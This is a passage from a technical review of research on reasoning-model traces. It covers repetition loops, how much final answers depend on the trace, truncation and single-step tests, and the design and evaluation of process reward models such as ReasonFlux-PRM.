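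All of these results come from Qwen3-8B and three kinds of puzzle in which a program can track the state of the problem. Li and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Three of the four kinds of repetition were less common at 8 billion than at 1.7 billion, but only the reuse of rejected hypotheses kept falling at 32 billion. The rate of abandoning viable branches didn't change with size. Larger models may therefore repeat themselves less without getting better at pursuing promising ideas.

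### Literal loops

Sometimes a model repeats the same words until it reaches its token limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. They tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, and at a temperature of 0 the software always picks the most probable one.

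Every model tested looped at low temperatures. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, although QwQ-32B, which generated its training traces, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

If OpenThinker3 had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more than its teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning and describe two ways this could happen.

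One is that the model falls back on easy steps. Suppose that at a certain point the training traces take the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and an easy but unproductive step, such as restating a fact, with probability $p$. The correct step varies from problem to problem, and the model can't tell which of $n$ equally common possibilities is right. To fit the training data as well as it can, it has to divide the probability of the correct step among all of them:

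$$P(\text{easy step}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each possible next step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

If $p$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 5, the easy step has a probability of 0.3 and each of the five steps that move forward has a probability of 0.14. The training traces move forward 70% of the time, but a model that always takes the most probable token never will. With $p$ at 0.3, three possible forward steps are enough for this to happen.

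Pipis and colleagues confirmed this by training a small model to walk through a graph in which five paths lead out from a central point and only one reaches the goal. At each point, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. At a temperature of 0, the trained model kept going back and forth between the start and the central point. It reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random.

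The other way is that the model repeats the same small mistake. In a second experiment, the training walks were equally likely to take any of the five paths and returned to the start after each wrong one. The model learned probabilities close to the correct 20%, but it tended to give the same paths slightly higher probabilities each time it came back. At a temperature of 0, it therefore kept taking the same wrong path, and its accuracy was 44%. With some randomness, accuracy rose to about 99%. Training on walks that were more likely to take untried paths also solved the problem, with 100% accuracy at a temperature of 0.

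Both patterns resemble loops in real traces. On one AIME problem about pairing letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a word from a pair. QwQ-32B made progress when it continued from the same point. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3 repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started over.

A loop tends to strengthen itself once it begins, because each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to another. In the graph experiment, it was enough for one training example in a thousand to contain a loop. The graphs are much simpler than real reasoning, though, and Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that other causes probably contribute.

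Literal loops are a small part of the repetition in traces at ordinary sampling settings. Pipis and colleagues' rule for detecting loops flagged only 3 of the 11,718 traces that Li and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-8B at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7.

Raising the temperature doesn't correct what the model failed to learn. In another version of Pipis and colleagues' graph experiment, the training walks sometimes took a wrong path from the central point. At a temperature of 1, the model escaped most of its loops and reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. Similarly, even at temperatures where OpenThinker3 had largely stopped looping, it wrote longer responses than QwQ-32B.

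## How the final answer is drawn from the trace

When a reasoning model begins its final answer, its input still includes the whole trace, with its failed branches, repeated calculations and any uncorrected errors. The model could copy the last result it reached, rewrite the successful steps in order, or solve the problem again from the question. The formula given earlier, $a_t \sim f(x, s, a_{<t})$, allows for all three.

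The simplest way to test whether the trace matters is to remove it. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a single sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so that the model went straight to its answer. On MATH-500, writing a real trace raised accuracy by roughly 10% in three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and by roughly 5% in R1 itself. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests, the small models gained again, but R1 gained very little outside mathematics. The trace therefore helps, though a strong model can often answer well without it.

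### Where the answer's tokens look

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and a larger weight lets more of that token's content through. Recording these weights while the model writes its answer shows where it might be getting its information.

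In Zhang and colleagues' three distilled models, the answer's tokens gave substantial weight to the trace, even more to earlier parts of the answer, and rather little to the question. The attention heads that focused most on the trace were mainly in the middle layers. When the researchers plotted a few of these heads, the focus usually started near the beginning of the trace and moved forward as the answer progressed. It often stopped at a "wait" or an "alternatively", where the trace had reached a solution and began to check it. Some plots had a second, parallel band, as if the head were following two solutions at once.

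Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, measured this forward movement on GSM8K, using two of the same distilled models and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They numbered positions in the trace from 0 to 1 and calculated an average position for each token $i$ of the answer:

$$y_i = \sum_j t_j \tilde{P}_{ij}$$

Here $t_j$ is the position of token $j$ in the trace, and $\tilde{P}_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention to the trace that falls on token $j$. In correct solutions, $y_i$ rose fairly steadily from the start of the answer to the end.

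An average position can be misleading, however. Suppose each line of the 24 example is one token, and a token in the answer divides its attention equally between steps 1 and 9. Its average position is then step 5, the start of an abandoned branch that received none of its attention. The full attention maps are more informative, and show that the answer's tokens repeatedly attend to a few passages, such as the conditions of the problem, the plan and the conclusion.

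Three annotators judged whether 200 solutions from the distilled Llama model showed this organised pattern, meaning a focus that moves forward and keeps returning to key passages. They agreed on 197:

| | Organised pattern | No organised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 159 | 12 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 23 |

Solutions with the pattern were correct 98% of the time, compared with 34% for those without it. The pattern also appeared on MATH-500, though less regularly, probably because the traces there are longer and revisit earlier work more often.

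Chen and colleagues interpret the organised pattern as a sign that the model has committed to one solution. But scattered attention could also result from a messy trace on a hard problem. To test whether the pattern could improve accuracy, they took the model's activations from correct solutions with organised attention, subtracted those from wrong solutions without it, and added the difference to its activations as it wrote. This raised accuracy by up to 2.6 points on their three main benchmarks.

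The largest improvement was on GSM8K, where the distilled Llama model went from 85.8% to 88.4%. The same technique reached 87.5% without any selection by attention pattern, so most of that gain didn't depend on attention patterns. The added direction also separates right solutions from wrong ones in general, and the researchers applied it during the trace as well as the answer, so the model may simply have reasoned better.

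#### From attention to dependence

A high attention weight doesn't prove that the answer depends on the passage that receives it. Zhang and colleagues found that answer tokens also gave noticeable weight to the first token of the whole text, a marker that contains no information about the problem. Some heads in the early layers spread their attention almost evenly, so the trace received a large total from them only because it was long.

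They therefore altered the activations directly, using pairs of artificial questions. In one pair, the first question asks whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and the second asks the same about a hexagon. They ran a model on both, copied activations from one run into the other at the point where the trace states its result, and measured how far the final answer shifted. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch to the other answer), copying the activations of a single token shifted the answer in the pentagon example by up to about 0.5. In the middle layers, this token's effect faded just as the tokens right before the answer began to have one. This suggests that the model carries the result from the trace to the answer in those layers.

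So the answer does depend on the trace, at least in this setting. But the altered token stated the result, so the experiment gives good evidence that the model takes a result from its trace, and much less evidence that it uses the reasoning behind that result.

### Errors that stay in the trace

The final answer sometimes repeats a mistake from the trace, as we would expect if it picks up whatever is written there. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem whose correct answer is $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, for which their smallest model answered $6r^2 - 4r$. The model had written in its trace that the constant term was 0, without giving a reason. As it wrote this, one of the middle-layer heads gave a high weight to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored. The model had apparently confused the zero $r^3$ term with the constant term.

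Most errors in a trace don't lead to a conclusion. Lee and colleagues used their graphs to follow each step that a language model had judged wrong. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of these steps had no path to any conclusion, 6.0% led to a correct one, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

An orderly answer can follow a trace full of errors because the result often depends on only a few of the steps, so the model doesn't need to correct every mistake. In the 24 example, the answer depends on steps 1, 7, 9 and 10, so an arithmetic error at step 2 probably wouldn't have changed it. When a model backtracks, it leaves behind the errors on the abandoned branch, and local checks correct some of the others. An error in a step the answer depends on can also be harmless, for instance if a second error cancels it or a later step uses the right value anyway.

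The figure of 79.6% is probably too high. An error can lead to a conclusion through many links, and if the automatic annotation missed just one, the error may look unused. The percentage should also be compared with the figure for correct steps, since many of those go unused too. Even the models' own corrections seldom supported a correct result. The share of errors that reach the answer may therefore be low more because the answer depends on little of a long trace than because the models are good at filtering out mistakes.

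The 14.4% figure is a share of wrong steps, not of traces. Errors could still spoil answers often, because a trace can have hundreds of steps and one bad step in the wrong place is enough to make the answer wrong.

### Cutting the trace short

To find out when a model reaches its answer, researchers cut the trace off at some point, insert the marker that ends it, and make the model answer immediately. They repeat this at later and later points to see what the model would have answered at each one.

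In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of the trace. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, averaged over four kinds of task. When it did, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. They conclude that much of the trace is explanation added after the decision.

The average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the figures for Qwen3-4B, excluding changes the model reversed almost immediately. The last column covers only traces in which the result changed.

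| Task | Result never changes | Average number of changes | Share of tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 0.61 | 43.1% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 23.5% | 1.64 | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 0.41 | 44.7% |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 98.8% | 0.02 | 56.6% |

Models hardly seem to need a trace to choose a tool. In mathematics, the answer changed in about three-quarters of traces, and on average the last change came around the middle of the trace. On harder tests, including AIME 2026 and GPQA-Diamond, 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the last change.

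These later tokens are redundant only in hindsight, since a check that confirms the result might have found a mistake. To avoid generating them, a developer needs a way to recognise the last change when it happens. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier on Qwen3-4B's activations to do this. It saved 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. On the mathematics problems, it saved 1,000 tokens and reduced accuracy by about 4%.

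Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, came to a more favourable view of the later steps. They cut traces at every tenth of their length, using three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond was between 31% and 42% with no trace and between 49% and 73% with all of it. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. (Qwen3-8B was an exception, because a formatting habit at the end of its traces pushed it towards option A.)

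A longer input might improve accuracy whatever it contains, so the researchers also gave the models substitutes of the same length as the real trace:

| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy compared with no trace, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

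This is some of the clearest evidence that the content of a trace matters. Text that only looks like reasoning does not help and can do considerable harm. The scrambled traces kept part of the benefit, perhaps because the words of the right trace, even out of order, still include the names and values needed for the answer.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A 25-point rise in accuracy requires the result to change on at least a quarter of the questions, but it can stay the same on the rest. Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice figures are consistent with this. On many questions the model has its result from the start, while on a minority the trace changes it, sometimes near the end. The change can also be for the worse. In Ballon and colleagues' tests, answers to 7% to 11% of the GPQA Diamond questions were right without a trace but wrong with a full one.

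Ballon and colleagues also gave stronger models partial traces that had led a weaker model to a wrong answer. Given the first fifth of such a trace, the stronger models answered 21% to 34% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly if they had to answer at once, and 43% to 68% if they could continue reasoning first. Further reasoning can thus partly make up for a bad start.

#### A late change of interpretation

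In those experiments, a longer trace mostly moved the model towards the correct option. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used questions with two legitimate readings. A listener who hears "Some boys play" will normally conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence is still strictly true if they all play. The researchers asked models whether the speaker believed that not all boys play, and cut the traces at various points.

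With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading, "not all", 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. In about two-thirds of the traces, the model gave the everyday reading when the trace was cut off at at least one early point, but the literal reading in its final answer. Qwen3-32B showed no early rise and only moved towards the literal reading. Most of the other models tested also became more literal with more reasoning, though DeepSeek-V4 became less literal on "some".

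The later part of these traces reverses the early result, so it clearly does more than explain a decision already made. The reversal isn't clearly an improvement, because most speakers intend the everyday reading. Kou and colleagues point out that cutting a trace is an intervention and doesn't reveal a hidden interpretation. The same caution applies to all experiments in which researchers cut traces short. They record what a model answers when interrupted, which may differ from anything it had "decided" while writing.

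### Answers that overturn the trace

A final answer can leave out something the trace includes, such as the use of a hint, and still give the same result. More surprisingly, the answer can give a different result from the one reached in the trace. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) reports many such cases in a study of ten open-weight reasoning models that take images as input.

The researchers used 3,000 questions about photographs, charts and mathematics problems printed as images. At the start of the trace they planted a false statement about the image, for instance that the walls of a bathroom are blue. Each false statement implied a particular wrong answer, so the researchers could tell whether the model had adopted it. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly both with no planted text and with a true statement planted in the same place. A mistake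 after the false statement was therefore unlikely to mean that the model had misread the image or that the question was too hard.

A neutral sentence planted in the trace left 94% to 96% of these answers correct. After a false statement, models correctly answered only 50% of the questions about photographs, 69% of those about charts and 78% of the mathematics problems. The figure for photographs rose to 86% when a written description replaced the image. Statements already in a model's trace can evidently outweigh what it could see by checking the image.

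Lyu and colleagues then used the same program to extract the result from the trace and from the final answer. Of the 24,451 traces, 2,914 explicitly settled on the false answer before the closing marker. The final answer was still correct in 742 of these, about a quarter. In one published example, the model settles on the false answer in its trace, then inspects the image again in the final answer and gets it right. The reverse, a correct result in the trace followed by the planted false answer, happened in only 22 traces.

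This is possible because the final answer is also step-by-step text, and the model can do new work as it writes, with the question and image still available. But the rate of about a quarter is unlikely to apply to reasoning models in general. Two models, MiMo-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, account for roughly three-fifths of the mismatches. The errors were also planted, and a model may treat its own mistakes differently.

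The count also depends on what is explicit in a trace. The paper's adoption rates imply that about 6,200 final answers gave the planted false result, but at most about 2,200 of the traces behind them contained an explicit conclusion in its favor. For the rest, an extraction program can't establish whether the trace and the answer agreed.

Even without planted errors, a trace can reach the correct result and the final answer can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the trace is long and full of "waits." As the model wrote the answer, its attention was spread thinly over the trace and moved back and forth instead of forward. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that a cluttered trace can make the correct result harder to pick up.

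### Testing single steps

Cutting a trace short tests the combined effect of everything written up to that point. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each step's effect separately. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, had the model answer immediately after that step, and compared its confidence in its original result with and without the change.

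They ran this comparison twice for every step. In one version the earlier steps were intact, which tests whether the result needs this step. In the other, the earlier steps had altered numbers as well, which tests whether the step can lead the model to the result with little support. If $N$ and $S$ are the differences in confidence in the two versions, the step's True-Thinking Score is

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right)$$

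Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence in its result from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are altered too. The score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.01 + 0.30), or 0.155. The model can reach its result without this step if the earlier steps are intact, but the step raises its confidence considerably when they are altered.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no effect, which they defined as a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these were intermediate calculations, and some were checks. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. High-scoring and low-scoring steps were mixed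 throughout the traces, although later steps tended to score higher.

The score does reflect which steps matter to the answer. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also found a direction in the models' activations that affected whether the models used a step. One test looked at cases where a distilled model had kept to the correct answer despite an altered step. Adding the direction to that step made the model switch to a wrong answer in 55% of these cases, compared with 4% for a random direction, so the model could evidently use the step but had not been doing so.

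Even so, "decorative" is a stronger word than the method justifies, for several reasons:

- The model has to answer right after the step, so a step that matters only because of what it leads to gets a low score. In the 24 example, the plan to make 6 at step 7 might do little for an immediate answer, but steps 9 and 10 depend on it.
- A model that notices the altered number and carries on with the right one gets the same low score as a model that never used the step.
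- If the model can already solve an easy problem without a trace, no single step can add much to its confidence.

The deletion test has a similar weakness. Later steps score higher on average and are more likely to state the result, so a shortened trace may keep the result even if it loses much of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their score is approximate and may miss some of the ways steps influence the result.

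Lee and colleagues tested single steps differently. They compared the relations stated in a trace with the influence of one step on another inside the model. To measure this influence, they used Thought Anchors, a method that Bogdan and colleagues introduced in 2025. It hides an earlier step from the model's attention and measures how much the token probabilities in a later step change. A large change suggests that the later step depends on the earlier one.

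If a trace's text closely reflected the model's computation, these scores should predict the links in Lee and colleagues' graphs. For QwQ-32B on AIME problems, the scores predicted the links better than chance but no better than a rule that linked each step to its nearest steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the causal relations inside the model don't match those stated in the text.

The mismatch could have less dramatic explanations. Some of the annotated links are wrong, and hiding one step has little effect if another contains the same information, as is likely in repetitive traces. Distance may also outweigh everything else, since nearby text strongly influences the wording of the next sentence whether or not it is a premise. The result is a good reason to distrust both measures as descriptions of what the model is doing, but it doesn't establish which of them is wrong.

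### Working, or text loosely tied to the answer

One reading of these findings is that the model uses the work in its trace to produce the answer. The strongest support comes from Ballon and colleagues' tests with substitute traces, in which a model gains far more from its own trace than from a scrambled one or one from another source. Altering the activations where the result appears in a trace also shifts the answer. In Lyu and colleagues' data, when the trace contained a correct result, the final answer almost never switched to the planted false one.

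On the other interpretation, the answer depends only weakly on the trace. Models often have an answer before they start the trace, continue for hundreds of tokens after reaching one, and write many steps that could change without affecting it. Sometimes the final answer contradicts the trace.

Much of this conflict comes from asking different questions. A trace can be essential as a whole even if most of its steps are not, just as finding a key may require searching ten rooms even though it was in only one. Task difficulty also matters, because a model that can answer immediately gains little from a trace. The evidence is consistent with a final answer that depends heavily on a few passages, particularly those that state results, and weakly on most of the rest.

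But a passage may still be harmful even if these tests show only weak dependence on it. The single-step tests measure an immediate answer or the wording of a later step, whereas Feng and colleagues' deletion test suggests that even an abandoned branch can harm the reasoning that follows it.

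## Scoring the steps of a trace with reward models

An outcome reward gives every step of a response the same credit. The model also learns nothing from a problem so hard that every attempt fails, because all the rewards in the group are then equal and $A_i$ is zero for each attempt. A process reward model (PRM), a separate model that scores the steps of a solution one by one, could fix both shortcomings.

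In best-of-N selection, developers use these scores to pick one of N responses written by a model. In beam search, the model continues only the unfinished solutions that the PRM scores as most promising. Developers can also add the scores to the reward in reinforcement learning, or use them to choose examples for fine-tuning.

### The first-error convention

A typical PRM is a language model with a small extra component that turns its activations at the end of each step into a number $q_t$ between 0 and 1. This is the estimated probability that the solution is still correct after step $t$. In training, each step has a label $y_t$, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the PRM learns by reducing the loss

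$$L_t = -\left[\,y_t \log q_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-q_t)\,\right]$$

If the PRM gives a step a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when the label is 1 and about 2.3 when the label is 0.

The labels are the expensive part. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset from OpenAI, people judged the steps by hand and stopped at the first error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the rule behind this formally. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the first $t$ steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. Then

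$$e_{t+1} \ge e_t$$

so a solution that has gone wrong can never become right again. Their reason is that later steps inherit the error, which leaves no clear sense in which each of them is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives nearly the same reason for defining its labels by the position of the first error.

The rule suits a linear final answer. If line 2 gives the wrong length for a side and line 5 uses that length to calculate an area, line 5 is wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. But the rule doesn't suit the chemistry trace described earlier, in which the model first gives an ethoxy group a weight of 31 and then corrects this to 45. Under the rule, the correction and everything after it still count as part of a failed solution.

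Another common method replaces the human annotators with sampling. A model continues the solution several times from a step, and the step counts as correct if a continuation reaches the right result. Self-correction causes the opposite mistake here, because a model that can recover from the value 31 will often reach the right result, and the wrong step then gets labeled correct.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct results. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model had made mistakes and then fixed them. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solutions to be correct.

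| PRM | No errors | Errors made and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

This test measures only false alarms, since a PRM that approved everything would score 100% on both sets. The Qwen model may have scored 88% partly because it missed the errors altogether. In another of the paper's tests, it approved 97% of correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it approved were correct. Solutions with corrections may also come from harder problems, which could lower their scores for other reasons. Still, a fall from 79% to 27% is large enough to suggest that some PRMs handle corrected mistakes badly.

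### ReasonFlux-PRM's diagnosis

Zou and colleagues tested whether existing PRMs can score whole traces. They took 1,000 problems from s1k, a set of human-chosen reasoning problems, each with a trace and final answer from both DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They scored every paragraph of the traces with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large PRM, and averaged the scores for each trace. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored somewhat higher on average than Gemini's, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. The distributions were more clearly separated when the PRM scored only the final answers.

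Zou and colleagues conclude that the PRM is poor at distinguishing good traces from bad ones. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it has no independent measure of which traces were better. If the two models' traces were about equally good, their scores should overlap. The clearer separation between scores for final answers could come from a difference in quality or in format.

Their next experiment uses a more useful measure, the accuracy of a fine-tuned model. Four PRMs each ranked about 59,000 Gemini traces together with their final answers, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each PRM's top 1,000. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples and on the 1,000 that people had chosen for s1k. The table shows the accuracies in percent.

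| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring traces | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring final answers | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
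| By people | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

Selecting with a poor PRM can be worse than selecting at random, as it was with Math-Shepherd on all four tests. But even when the largest PRM scored traces, its selection closed most of the gap between random and human selection on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, and it matched human selection on AIME24.

Comparing the two rows for the largest PRM directly tests whether traces are the problem, and the rows barely differ. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the rise from 33.3% to 36.7% is one more correct answer. The gains on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond were four problems out of 500 and three out of 198, and AIME25 didn't change. In total, scoring final answers instead of traces gained eight problems out of 743. Fine-tuning the same model again on the same data could easily change the results by that much. The experiment shows large differences between PRMs but gives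 little evidence that the structure of traces causes them.

### How ReasonFlux-PRM scores a step

Zou and colleagues address this by training a process reward model on traces paired with their final answers. They build the target score for each step from three parts, which they call alignment, quality and coherence.

Alignment measures how much a step of the trace resembles a step of the final answer:

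$$r_t^{\text{align}} = \text{sim}\big(\Phi(s_t), \Phi(a_t)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a model that turns text into a list of numbers, and "sim" is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is higher for texts with similar content. This part is meant to penalise steps that are off-topic or made up.

To score a step's quality, GPT-4o reads the question, the earlier steps and the final answer, then judges whether the step is logically sound. Zou and colleagues added this score so that a useful step would not lose too much credit for looking different from the final answer.

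Coherence compares a step with the one before it:

$$r_t^{\text{coh}} = \log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}),\Phi(s_t))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{s'\in\mathcal{N}}\exp\big(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}),\Phi(s'))/\tau\big)}$$

The set $\mathcal{N}$ contains steps from unrelated traces, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the score. A step scores well if it is more similar to its predecessor than the steps in $\mathcal{N}$ are.

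A softmax then turns the three scores into weights that add up to 1, with larger scores getting larger weights:

$$r_t^{\text{step}} = \sum_k w_k\, r_t^k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{r_t^k}}{\sum_j e^{r_t^j}}$$

Suppose a step scores 0.2 for alignment, 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for coherence. The weights are then about 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31, so the reward is 0.23 × 0.2 + 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.62, compared with 0.53 for a plain mean. The highest score gets the most weight, which helps a sound step that doesn't resemble the answer.

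It helps bad steps in the same way, because the formula treats the three scores alike. A step with 0.9 for alignment and 0.2 for quality also gets 0.62, even though the step is probably a mistake that the final answer repeats. The scores may also be on different scales, because coherence can exceed 1 and cosine similarity can't. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the previous step has a similarity of 0.8, and ten unrelated steps each have a similarity of 0.3, coherence comes to about 2.7. Without rescaling, coherence would get about 80% of the weight in the example above.

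Zou and colleagues also score each trace as a whole. GPT-4o condenses the trace and the final answer into a template, a short list of the main steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then tries to solve the same problem five times by following the template. The trajectory reward is the share of correct attempts, so three correct attempts give 0.6. This tests whether the strategy works for another model, regardless of any detours in the original trace. But the reward also depends on how hard the problem is, since the smaller model may solve an easy one with almost any template. The instructions also allow templates to include calculations and the conclusion, so some templates may contain the answer.

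The PRM learns to predict both kinds of reward from the text, so it doesn't need GPT-4o or the repeated attempts once it is trained. Its overall score for a response is

$$R = \text{mean}(u_1, \dots, u_T) + \alpha v$$

where $u_t$ is the reward it predicts for step $t$, $v$ is the trajectory reward it predicts, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of $v$. In reinforcement learning, the researchers combine this score with the usual reward for a correct result, $r_{\text{out}}$:

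$$r_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{out}} + \beta R$$

The process reward model (PRM) takes the final answer as input when it scores each step of the trace. This works for choosing among finished responses, but not for guiding a model partway through a trace, when there is no final answer yet.

### The gains and where they come from

The model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples chosen by ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored 40.0% on AIME24, 33.3% on AIME25, 84.8% on MATH500 and 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond. Compared with a model fine-tuned on examples chosen by people, it solved two more problems on AIME24 and the same number on AIME25, and it scored about 6 points higher on both MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. Those gains are much larger than the difference between scoring traces and scoring final answers.

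The researchers also varied $\alpha$, the weight of the trajectory reward, and the results raise questions about the step scores:

| Test | $\alpha$ = 0.1 | $\alpha$ = 0.8 | $\alpha$ = 1.0 | $\alpha$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AIME25 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| MATH500 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.2 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the selection depends mostly on the step scores and does better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on MATH500 but worse on both AIME tests. Much of ReasonFlux-PRM's advantage may therefore come from the trajectory reward, which doesn't score individual steps. No single value of $\alpha$ in the table matches the main result, because the 40.0% on AIME24 appears at 0.8 and the 84.8% on MATH500 at 1.0.

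The paper also gives conflicting accounts of where the examples were selected from. One appendix describes the pool as the 59,000 Gemini traces, and another as OpenThoughts-114K, whose traces come from DeepSeek-R1. If ReasonFlux-PRM's examples came from the R1 traces while the other methods' examples came from the Gemini traces, better source traces could explain part of the gain.

The reinforcement learning results don't have this flaw, because every version used the same problems. Compared with rewarding correct results alone, adding ReasonFlux-PRM's score to the reward raised average accuracy on the four tests by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adding the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was not built for traces, raised it by 0.8 and 2.2 points. Zou and colleagues averaged 16 runs of each test, which makes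 small differences on AIME more meaningful. In a separate comparison of four values of $\beta$, 0.8 worked best, which leaves only a fifth of the weight on whether the result is correct.

The reported average gain in best-of-N selection was 6.3%. Accuracy kept rising as the number of candidates increased from 2 to 16, while with other process reward models it levelled off or rose more slowly.

### Do steps of the trace match steps of the answer?

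The alignment formula compares step $t$ of the trace with step $t$ of the answer, so it only works if both texts have the same number of steps in the same order. They rarely do. The 24 example has 11 steps in the trace and one in the answer. In one of the paper's case studies, the trace has 11 scored steps and the answer has 9. One extra step early in the trace would also shift every later comparison by one, so a correct calculation would be compared with the wrong line of the answer.

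A more flexible version could compare each step with the most similar part of the answer. This would fix the numbering, but it would still assume that a good step resembles the answer, and steps that rule something out often don't. In the 24 game, a player who shows that a set of remaining numbers can't reach 24 has made progress, but a clean answer wouldn't mention those numbers.

Resemblance to the final answer is also weak evidence of a step's quality when that answer is wrong. In the capacitor problem described earlier, the trace contains two values for an error, 4.33 and 6 picofarads. The usual rule for independent errors gives 4.33, but the final answer uses 6. Alignment would score the step that gives 6 higher because the model kept that value.

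In practice the trained PRM may be stricter than its formula. In one case study, the task is to find the greatest value of $-a^2 + 1/b^2$, where $a$ lies between −6 and −2 and $b$ between 3 and 5. The trace minimizes $-a^2$ instead of maximizing it, and the final answer repeats the mistake. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored the first two steps of the trace above 0.98 but the faulty step only 0.30, even though that step agreed with the answer. However, this trace is linear and never corrects itself. The other case study, a correct solution to the same problem, has no corrected mistake either, so neither one tests how the PRM scores self-correction, the behaviour that makes traces hard to score.

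The coherence score compares only neighbouring steps, so it can't detect contradictions between distant ones. It penalises a change of topic even when the model is right to abandon a failed approach, and it would give a high score to a model that repeats the same sentence. Zou and colleagues varied the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but did not test the PRM without alignment or without coherence, so it isn't clear whether either one helps.

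### Independent tests on long traces

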